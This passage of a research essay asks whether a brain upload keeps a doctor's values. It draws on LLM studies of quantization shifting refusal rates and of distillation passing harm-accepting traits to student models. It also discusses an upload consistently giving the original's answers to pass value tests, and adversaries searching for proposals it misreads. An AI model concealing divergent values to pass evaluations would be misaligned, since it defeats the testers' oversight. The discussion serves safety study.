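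*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) examined whether any error of the same size would have the same effect as quantization. It tested three small models and found two clear changes, in opposite directions. On one set of harmful requests, a 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 complied 34.8 percent of the time, compared with 45.0 percent for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests with similar wording. On a different test, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 produced harmful text 24.2 percent of the time, up from 18.0 percent for the original.

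Kaya then made control copies by shuffling the rounding errors among the weights or replacing them with random errors of the same size. Individual control copies shifted by up to several points in either direction, but their average shift was close to zero. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error reversed the effect. Halving the errors in Llama reduced its shift from 10.3 points to 5.8. With the errors halved, the standard measure of how well Llama predicts text had barely changed.

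In these results, some rounding errors made the weights too strong and others made them too weak, yet together they pushed behaviour in one direction. Random errors would cancel only on average, over many different sets of errors. An upload has just one set, and all thousand copies would share it, so even random mistakes by the builders could bias every copy's behaviour in the same direction.

Copies made with more precise 8-bit rounding, which allows 256 values per weight, did better. None of Kaya's three models showed a significant change in how often it complied, but 3 to 10 percent of individual responses switched between harmful and harmless. Kaya attributes this to requests where the model was about equally likely to comply or refuse, so a tiny change early in the reply could change the outcome.

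Many individual decisions can therefore change while the average stays the same. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports a test of 320 harmful requests in which researchers applied 4-bit compression to the working record of the conversation kept by a model called Mixtral. Mixtral refused 37.5 percent of the requests before compression and 38.4 percent afterwards, but it complied with 19 of the 120 it had originally refused (15.8 percent) and began refusing about 22 others. Some of this is probably the same wavering that Kaya found, since 8-bit compression had already reversed 10 percent of Mixtral's refusals.

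If the doctor wavers on evenly balanced questions, it would be tolerable for her upload to waver on them too. An upload that refused as many proposals as she would, but not the same ones, would be a failed copy.

### What a student learns from its teacher

Distillation can also transmit preferences that nobody meant to teach. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student becomes more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal, although it has never seen the instruction.

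The effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained a small set of extra weights and left the student's own weights unchanged, but it disappeared when they trained the whole network. It also depended heavily on the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. In one experiment, a student picked up something more like a habit tied to one setting than a general love of wolves, its teacher's favourite animal. It mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers under the same instructions as in training, but in only 13 to 20 percent under different ones.

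In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) studied a trait closer to a value. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 scenarios involving possible harm to people, one to avoid the harm and the other to accept it. Both versions then served as teachers, answering thousands of science and mathematics questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every version of the teacher could answer correctly, then trained separate student models on each teacher's answers, which contained no harmful requests or refusals.

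Finally, they tested every model on scenarios in which an AI manager must choose between its business goal and avoiding a risk of harm to people. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each model avoided the harm, followed by its score on a knowledge test.

| Model | Harm-avoiding version, or its student | Harm-accepting version, or its student |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, Qwen3-32B | 56.3 (knowledge 74.5) | 24.9 (knowledge 74.0) |
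| Student, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 (knowledge 56.0) | 31.0 (knowledge 57.9) |
| Student, Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5 (knowledge 64.2) | 28.1 (knowledge 64.1) |

The students of the two teachers had nearly equal knowledge scores but differed by 28 and 23 points in how often they avoided harm. Later safety training with preference optimization, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, made the students more cautious. But students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the unmodified model did after the same training.

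To find out how the trait passed from teacher to student, Tang and Yen looked for places in the answers where the two teachers would have chosen different next words. These made up about 2 percent of the text and often involved ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". When the students didn't learn from those words, the gap shrank from 28 to 20 points in one student and from 23 to 10 in the other. Leaving out the same number of other words did not shrink it.

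The remaining gap shows that some of the signal lies elsewhere. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found something similar in another experiment. Its measure of a hidden trait rose from 2.0 to 8.5 as the number of training examples grew from 10,000 to 60,000. When the researchers excluded from each example the first word where the teacher and the untrained student differed, the measure still reached 7.1.

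This is some of the best evidence for Cannell's view. The students picked up their teachers' attitudes to harm from answers to science questions, so recordings of the doctor at work might contain more about her conscience than anyone could see by watching. Both students in the table also ended up fairly close to their teachers' overall rates of avoiding harm.

But the transfer was inconsistent. The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen used a different family of teachers, and Granite showed little difference between the students of the two versions. On benchmarks of openly harmful requests, the students showed no clear pattern. The experiment also gave the teachers one strong, artificial trait and then looked for that trait, so it doesn't show that distillation could transfer all the smaller dispositions that make one conscientious doctor decide differently from another.

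The upload could also acquire somebody else's values in the same way. Tang and Yen had other models rewrite the teachers' answers before training the students. The students still picked up the teachers' traits, and sometimes shifted further in ways that depended on which model did the rewriting. If the company trained the missing parts of the upload on recordings from other people, or used an AI to clean up the doctor's own recordings, the upload might pick up some of their attitudes from data unrelated to ethics.

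### Small errors over many steps

Another problem with imitation is that a copy's mistakes affect the situations it faces later. Ross and Bagnell analysed this in 2010. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a good driver, which mostly show a car in the middle of its lane. If the program drifts towards the edge, it reaches a position the recordings hardly cover, so it is more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

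Let e be the chance of a mistake at each step while the copy is in familiar situations, and T the number of steps. In the worst case, every step after the first mistake also goes wrong. A mistake at the first step then ruins T steps, a mistake at the second ruins T − 1, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is at most

e × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] ≈ eT²/2,

so the cost can grow in proportion to eT². If something puts the copy back on course after each mistake, the expected cost is only eT. With e = 0.001 and T = 100, eT² is 10 and eT is 0.1. (The worst case works out at 4.9 bad steps, because eT² leaves out the factor of a half.)

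That average is a poor guide to what an observer would see. About 90 percent of runs would contain no mistakes, and the rest would go wrong for about half their length. Someone who watched ten runs would have more than a one in three chance of seeing no mistakes.

A trained learning rule is especially prone to this problem because each change it makes to a synapse becomes the starting point for the next. The 2026 memo suggests that builders could probably distil a few seconds of an emulation's behaviour with fairly few resources, but expresses doubt that they could do the same for how a person's thoughts and beliefs develop over months or years.

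The usual remedy in machine learning is to let the copy act, see where it ends up, and ask the original what to do there. Tang and Yen tried something similar by having students write their own answers while a teacher scored them. Students of the two teachers again differed in how often they avoided harm, by 7 and 9 points. The doctor could help correct her upload's decisions this way, at least in situations she can understand. But she can't report how her synapses would have changed over six months she didn't live through.

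A laboratory might be able to get that information by putting living neurons into a state that the simulated ones had reached, applying the same inputs, and correcting the model if the two responded differently. The brain's own adjustments to its excitability may also help, but they only return activity to a normal range, and the brains of people with very different values all work within that range.

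### How far does the comparison with AI models go?

The experiments on language models probably exaggerate some of the risks for an upload. Kaya cites earlier research showing that refusal depends mostly on the first few words of a reply and on a single direction in the model's internal activity. Developers also add refusal late in training. A person's conscience develops over decades and is presumably less concentrated, so small errors might do less damage to it. Brains have also evolved to work with unreliable parts, whereas the models in these studies were not trained to cope with rounded weights.

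An emulation with an accurate connectome would also start much closer to its original than Tang and Yen's student models did to their teachers, since several students were built from a different company's model than their teacher was. This is only partly reassuring, because McCoy's hundred networks started almost identical and still learned different rules.

In other respects, the experiments are too easy. Developers can ask a model and its copy the same question and compare their written replies. The quantized models also didn't learn during testing, so those studies don't show whether two minds that start out alike would drift apart with experience. And refusing a harmful request is much simpler than deciding whether to let a company edit a thousand copies of oneself.

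### Which gaps are safe to train?

Using machine learning to fill gaps in an emulation is fairly harmless when the measurements of a part allow only one solution, or when all the solutions they allow would behave alike. The measurements must also cover the conditions in which the part will be used. Training is risky when the only requirement is that the whole upload seems right.

| What is missing | What the builder trains it on | Risk to values |
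|---|---|---|
| A faster substitute for a detailed neuron model | As many examples as needed from the detailed model | Low, if the detailed model is accurate |
| The strength of a synapse, estimated from its size | Synapses for which technicians have measured both | Low for similar cells in similar conditions |
| A few cell properties in a well-mapped circuit | Varied recordings of the same circuit | Usually low |
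| Thousands of cell properties across the brain | Whether overall activity looks normal | High, because many different settings would pass |
| Responses to neuromodulators | Whether the upload's personality seems right to friends | High, especially under stress or illness |
| A learning rule | How quickly the upload learns new skills | High, because a different rule could teach skills equally well |

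The first row describes Beniaguev, Segev and London's imitation of a simulated cortical neuron. Replacing the whole doctor with a network trained on her conversations is also distillation, but it is very different.

The size of the trained part matters, as does the data. A single adjustable number can do little except make the surrounding circuit more or less accurate, but a large, flexible network can take over the circuit's work. The decoder may have done this when it connected a worm's brain to a fly's body and the body walked.

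Learning rules are the most important gap on this list, and builders might be able to move them into a safer row by measuring them. According to the 2026 memo, they would need to know how a given series of inputs changes each type of neuron, starting from a given state, over a given time. Nobody knows how many of these measurements would be enough, but the memo estimates that a million would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

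Builders might have to do most of this only once because, according to the memo, people probably differ more in their wiring than in their learning rules. They would still need to check how the doctor's genes affect her learning rules. A more serious difficulty is that technicians would take most of the measurements from neurons grown in a dish, which have never been in a person who was tired, frightened or in love. A rule that fits those cells perfectly could still wrongly predict how the doctor's own neurons would change after a bad night on the wards.

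## How could a divergence in values be detected?

The hospital's first idea will probably be to ask the upload more questions. Suppose it picks 300 situations at random from the doctor's working life, and the upload never makes a choice that she clearly wouldn't have made. If the upload's true failure rate is f and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

(1 − f)ⁿ.

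With 300 tests, this chance drops to 5 percent when f is about 1 percent. The hospital can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the upload fails less than about 1 percent of the time. (A handy approximation for this upper bound is 3/n.)

A bound of 1 percent may not be good enough for a thousand copies. If each copy makes 50 decisions a day, a 1 percent failure rate means 500 bad decisions a day. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 tests. The tests are also unlikely to be independent. If the 300 questions fall into 30 groups, and an upload that gets one question right will get the rest of its group right too, the hospital has effectively run 30 tests and the bound is nearly 10 percent.

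More seriously, the bound applies only to the kind of situation the hospital sampled. Proposals to edit a thousand copies of the doctor have never come up on the wards, so an upload could agree to every such proposal and still pass all 300 tests, or any larger number drawn from the wards.

The upload might also pass because it knows what the doctor would say. Linssen and Koene mention that people sometimes exaggerate or try to look good on psychological tests, and that test designers can catch some of this by checking for inconsistent answers. But an upload whose values had changed would still remember the doctor's opinions, so it could consistently give her answers if it wanted to. It might not even be pretending. Patient EVR sincerely described good conduct and then made terrible decisions.

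### Letting tests set the level of detail

Linssen and Koene want builders to use tests throughout the design of an emulation, not just on the result. They define fidelity as how closely the emulation's characteristics match the original person's on a large battery of tests. Builders would try versions with different amounts of detail and choose the one with the highest fidelity their resources allow.

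Some of the tests measure the network's activity, such as how often neurons fire, how their spikes are spaced, and how the network responds to stimulation. Others are ordinary psychological tests of memory, language, planning and social understanding, along with questions about the person's past and field of expertise. The upload should match the original rather than score well, so an upload of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

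Simulation software moves time forward in small steps, and shorter steps require more computation. If the steps are too long, the simulated neurons start firing in unison, purely because of the software. This fault fades as the steps get shorter, so a modeler can shorten them until it is gone. This works because modelers know what the fault looks like, but nobody has a list of the faults that a coarse emulation would cause in moral judgment.

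The approach could also encourage builders to cut the wrong things, because a company trying to get the best score for its money will save on whatever the tests don't measure. For instance, if no test makes the upload fail at something repeatedly, the company will have little reason to pay to simulate astrocytes. Linssen and Koene accept that a comprehensive battery of tests is necessary but not sufficient, and that nobody has agreed on which tests to include or what score is adequate.

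They also expect that losing a biological body would change anyone's personality and goals, so they suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload. Testing that early is sensible for checking stored preferences, but it would miss an error in the emulation's learning rule.

Koene discussed the level of detail in a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He had attended the Oxford workshop, but he thought the resulting roadmap concentrated on scanning and neglected system identification, which means working out what an unknown system does by measuring its inputs and outputs. He considered this fundamental to how much detail an emulation needs. He proposed dividing the brain into pieces small enough to identify, then checking that the reassembled pieces work like the whole. He suspected that builders would collect most of their data at one level and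 go deeper in some places.

Small pieces of brain tissue are much easier to test than people, since an experimenter can give a few cells thousands of different inputs in an afternoon. But the experimenter still has to decide which kinds of input matter. Experimenters who record every spike entering the tissue but ignore the neuropeptides diffusing into it may find a rule for how the tissue responds that holds only at the peptide levels present during the recording.

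### Disturbing the brain and the model

A model that works for the same reasons as a brain should also fail in the same way when both are disturbed. In the earlier example with two neurons, the student network had the wrong gains (1.6 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 1) but did its ordinary task perfectly. Silencing the first neuron in each network reveals the mismatch. If the second neuron then receives an input of 1, the teacher outputs 1 and the student outputs 0.4.

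Zanichelli and colleagues recommend that researchers collecting data for emulations manipulate neural activity as well as record it. Carboncopies, the foundation where Linssen and Koene work, responded to Eon's announcement with *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, which argues that builders should judge an emulation by how well its internal activity corresponds to the animal's, rather than how well it performs a task. They should check, for instance, whether a simulated fly's internal compass behaves like a real one, and what its neurons do when it has no task. Manipulating the activity makes this comparison a stricter test, because two networks can have similar activity for different reasons.

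Researchers could subject the doctor only to mild disturbances, such as a missed night of sleep or a dose of a drug. They could then simulate the same disturbance in the upload and compare how much the doctor's and the upload's choices changed. A drug is especially informative because it acts on particular receptors all over the brain, and an upload without those receptors has no natural way to respond. Linssen and Koene's list of possible tests includes giving an upload a simulated drug that induces mystical experiences.

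Readers of Preserving Hope's essay on the Eon fly disagreed about how hard it would be to detect a missing chemical pathway. One pointed out that an ordinary dose of LSD leaves perhaps a millionth of a gram in the brain, or about ten molecules per synapse, yet dramatically alters a person's mental state. A model could therefore work well until something activated a pathway its builders had left out. Another reader replied that LSD also has obvious effects on small groups of neurons in a dish, so builders could catch such an error without simulating a whole brain. This is a good reply for LSD, which we already know to test, but it is less reassuring for a pathway that becomes active only after weeks of isolation, a condition nobody may have thought to reproduce in a dish.

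### Questions that divide rival models

If builders fill gaps by training, they can end up with many versions of the upload that all pass the same tests. With a hundred such versions, they could search a huge number of imaginary situations for the ones where the versions disagree, and ask the doctor only about those. If each question split the remaining versions in half, seven yes-or-no answers would reduce the hundred to one. In practice she would need to answer more, since she wavers on close questions and few questions would split the versions so evenly.

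The method would also be useful for questions she can't answer. If half the candidates agreed to the edit and half refused, the builders would learn that their measurements don't determine what she would do. They would have no good reason to trust any single candidate's answer.

Comparing candidate emulations with one another can't reveal a mistake they all share. A hundred uploads without astrocytes might agree about everything and all be wrong. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they use digital twins, which are models trained to predict the activity of a particular animal's neurons. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* used such models to screen more than a million images per neuron, far more than any animal could look at, and checked the results in other models. The paper acknowledges that its reliance on models instead of direct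 experiments is an important limitation.

### When a model misses a difference

Another way to find a model's mistakes is to look for things it treats as identical but people don't. Two stimuli are metamers for a system if they differ physically but produce the same response in it. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks that recognise images. They recorded a network's internal activity at one stage as it processed a photograph, then gradually adjusted an image of random noise until it produced almost the same activity at that stage.

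If the network ignored only what people ignore, people should have been able to recognise the new image. Feather and colleagues asked 22 people to sort metamers from five networks into 16 categories. When the metamers matched the original photographs at a late stage of processing, people did little better than the roughly 6 percent expected from guessing. Many of these images looked like noise, but the networks still classified them like the originals.

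The five networks had ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a benchmark of how well models predict brain activity, so a good score didn't prevent the problem. Training the networks to resist deliberately misleading images made the metamers easier to recognise but didn't eliminate the difference. None of the networks was an emulation, so this result doesn't show that a model built from a brain scan would make similar mistakes.

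Researchers could search for two proposals that cause nearly the same activity in the upload's brain but that the doctor would consider very different. For example, the upload might respond to the edit just as it responds to a routine request for pain relief. This test would detect distinctions that the doctor makes and the upload has lost, but it would miss any that only the upload makes. *MAME*, which uses people's responses to guide a search for metamers, might help find those.

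A model's mistakes about images nobody would normally see can still matter, because somebody who wanted a particular answer could search for such mistakes. If the company had its own copy of the upload, it could try millions of versions of its proposal until it found one that the upload mistook for something harmless.

### Predicting what a living mouse will do

The most impressive test of a brain model on new kinds of input is in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025). The model is a digital twin of part of the mouse's visual cortex, a learned approximation rather than an emulation. It predicts the activity of each recorded neuron from a video and the mouse's eye position, running speed and pupil size.

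The team trained the central part of the model on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching natural videos. They then froze it and fitted the remaining parts to new mice, again using only natural videos. Finally, they tested the model on other stimuli, including still photographs, flashing dots, moving dots and drifting patches of stripes.

Each neuron's score was the correlation between its predicted and recorded activity, divided by an estimate of the best correlation any model could achieve given the noise in the neuron. A perfect model would score 1. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from a new mouse, the typical neuron scored above 0.65 on unseen natural videos. Models trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour of recordings to do as well. Sixteen minutes of natural video were enough for a score above 0.55 on drifting stripes, which had never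 appeared in training.

These scores leave plenty of room for error. The square of a score is the share of predictable variation that the model captures, so a score of 0.65 means 42 percent and 0.55 means 30 percent. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a certain angle, and the model did better at the simpler task of predicting that angle. Wang and colleagues measured it separately in three living mice and in the model. The typical difference was 4 degrees for the most selective 11 percent of neurons and 7 degrees for a larger group containing 43 percent of the neurons.

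This is good evidence that a trained model can predict how a brain responds to a kind of input it wasn't trained on, so gap-filling could work. But the mice only watched a screen and didn't have to choose or learn anything. Moving stripes also resemble natural video much more than the company's proposal resembles a day on the wards.

When Wang and colleagues removed the part of the model that uses running speed and pupil size to track the mouse's alertness, predictive accuracy fell by only 2.8 percent. A builder who cared only about average accuracy might leave that part out to save money. But an average could hide a much larger loss of accuracy when a mouse is frightened or exhausted.

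A model can also have a systematic error and still predict well. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* examined where on the screen each neuron was most responsive. The digital twin's settings placed these locations closer to the centre than the traditional measurements did. This might be because the model's design is biased or because the traditional method is less realistic. When the researchers applied the traditional method to the model's neurons, the results closely matched those from the mice. A fair comparison therefore has to measure the brain and the model in the same way.

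*Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers plan to build a digital twin of the human brain, trained on data they will collect over five years. It also reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Checking the twin would be harder than checking the mouse model, because researchers can't record tens of thousands of individual neurons in a healthy person.

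### Practising on systems with known answers

Researchers can also test their methods on a system they understand completely. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Anders Sandberg proposed a "neural pretty printer". It would convert an artificial network that performs a known computation into realistic model neurons, fold these into a three-dimensional block of imaginary tissue, and simulate a scan of the block. A team that had never seen the original network would then try to reconstruct it from the scan.

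Carboncopies' *The Brain Emulation Challenge* describes a working project whose organisers generate virtual brain tissue with hidden functions and release increasingly difficult sets of simulated scans. Carboncopies says the most important part of the scoring is whether the reconstructed circuit still performs the hidden functions.

A reconstruction contest would be a good way to study value generalization on a small scale. The organisers could ask entrants to reconstruct a hidden network that almost always chooses option A but switches to B in one rare combination of circumstances. Unlike researchers studying a real brain, the organisers would know that this exception existed and exactly when it applied, so they could check whether a reconstruction that did well on common inputs had kept it.

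However, imaginary tissue contains only the mechanisms its designers know about, so a reconstruction method could get a perfect score on it and still miss an unknown signalling pathway in a real brain.

In a 2023 conversation, Davidad suggested testing emulation on organoids, which are small lumps of human neurons grown in the lab. Researchers could record all the activity in a transparent organoid while it was alive, then slice and scan it, and see whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recordings. He knew of nobody trying this at the time. Another participant pointed out that an organoid doesn't do anything in particular, so there is no behaviour to check. A worm would be better for this, because researchers could test whether its upload remembered where or how it had learned to look for food.

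The proposed experiment with flies that have learned to like or dislike a smell would also work. Researchers should record each fly's choices among new smells before scanning its brain, and a separate team should build the emulation without seeing those choices, so that nobody can tune it to match them. An emulation that was only guessing would get at least 15 of 20 evenly balanced choices right about 2 percent of the time. The emulation should also predict its original's choices better than it predicts those of other flies with the same training. Otherwise, the researchers would have copied only what flies generally learn.

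### The fidelity ladder

None of these tests directly shows which layers of detail a person's values depend on. An experiment that could, at least in principle, is to start with a very detailed emulation and remove one layer at a time, like taking rungs off a ladder. It would go like this:

1. Copy the full model and replace one layer with the best simple substitute.
2. Tune the simplified copy until it passes the ordinary tests, as a real builder would.
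3. Put both models in a series of situations, from familiar to very strange, starting from the same state each time.
4. Run each situation many times and record how often each model makes each choice.
5. Note the first situation where the difference is larger than the original's normal variation can explain.

The evidence from animals and patients suggests where to look first:

| Layer removed | Substitute | Where choices might first differ |
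|---|---|---|
| Differences between individual cells | An average for each cell type | Inputs unlike those used for tuning |
| Changing neuromodulator levels | Constant typical levels | After a fright or a sleepless night |
| Astrocytes | One slow variable per brain region | After repeated failure |
| Plasticity | Fixed synapses | After days or months of new experience |

The experimenters would also have to remove layers in pairs. In the model of the crab's stomach circuit, different electrical currents could do the same job at different temperatures. If two layers of an emulation can similarly substitute for each other, removing either one alone might leave the upload's values unchanged while removing both changed them.

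Researchers have done smaller experiments of this kind. Wang and colleagues removed parts of their mouse model. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes another experiment, in which researchers rewired a detailed model of the cortex using more specific rules about which cells inhibitory neurons connect to. But both studies looked at neural activity, not choices.

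The ladder's weakness is that it only measures how far each simplified model departs from the full one. If the full model lacks something the doctor's brain has, every simplified model lacks it too, so they could all give the same wrong result for the edit. Builders could instead start with a coarse model and add detail until its choices stopped changing, but the next layer of detail might change them again.

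The experimenters therefore need independent reasons to trust the full model, such as successful predictions about living animals. They could get these for a fly or perhaps a mouse long before a person. But a ladder for flies would provide little evidence about a human conscience. And if builders ever had a human emulation they fully trusted, they could use it, and the ladder would mainly help them make emulations that need less computation.

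### A million test subjects

A human version of the experiment would also require a very large number of minds. Detecting a shift from 50 to 55 percent takes about 1,600 runs of each model in each situation. Testing the full model and four simplified ones in 100 situations would therefore take 800,000 runs. Removing layers in pairs would add six models and bring the total to 1.76 million. The experimenters could look for large differences first, since detecting a shift from 50 to 80 percent would take only about 40 runs of each model per situation.

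Each test run might create a conscious person, ask her a distressing question and then delete her. Some of the simplified versions could also suffer. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap emulations might develop mental disorders that don't exist in nature, and note that there is no agreement on what would give an upload moral status.

Yudkowsky's proposal to check only small pieces of brain would avoid most of this problem, but it would miss the errors the ladder is meant to find, which appear only in a whole person's choices. A reasonable compromise would be to run ladders on artificial networks and simple animals, use small pieces of human tissue to check the mechanisms that seem to matter, and simulate whole people only for the few questions that remain.

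The doctor could agree to all of this before anyone scanned her brain. But the simplified models would be edited copies of her, so the experimenters would have to decide whether she can consent for those copies, which is one of the questions they wanted the upload to answer.

### Grading an upload

A buyer would want these results summarised in a grade. Eon Systems wrote in March 2026 that it was drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations and uploads and would ask for comments, but it doesn't seem to have published the framework by early December.

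Existing schemes for evaluating emulations are partial. Carboncopies lists measures for reconstructions of virtual tissue, such as whether the mix of neuron types is right, how well each neuron's firing matches the original, and whether the model predicts behaviour. It also says the field has not yet agreed on what counts as a successful brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues' scales cover more, including behaviour outside familiar conditions.

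None of these schemes grades values separately. A grade for values should come with a list of the situations the testers tried, how often they tried each, and how long the upload had been running at the time. A hospital could then see whether "no failures in 300 tests" included any unusual situations.
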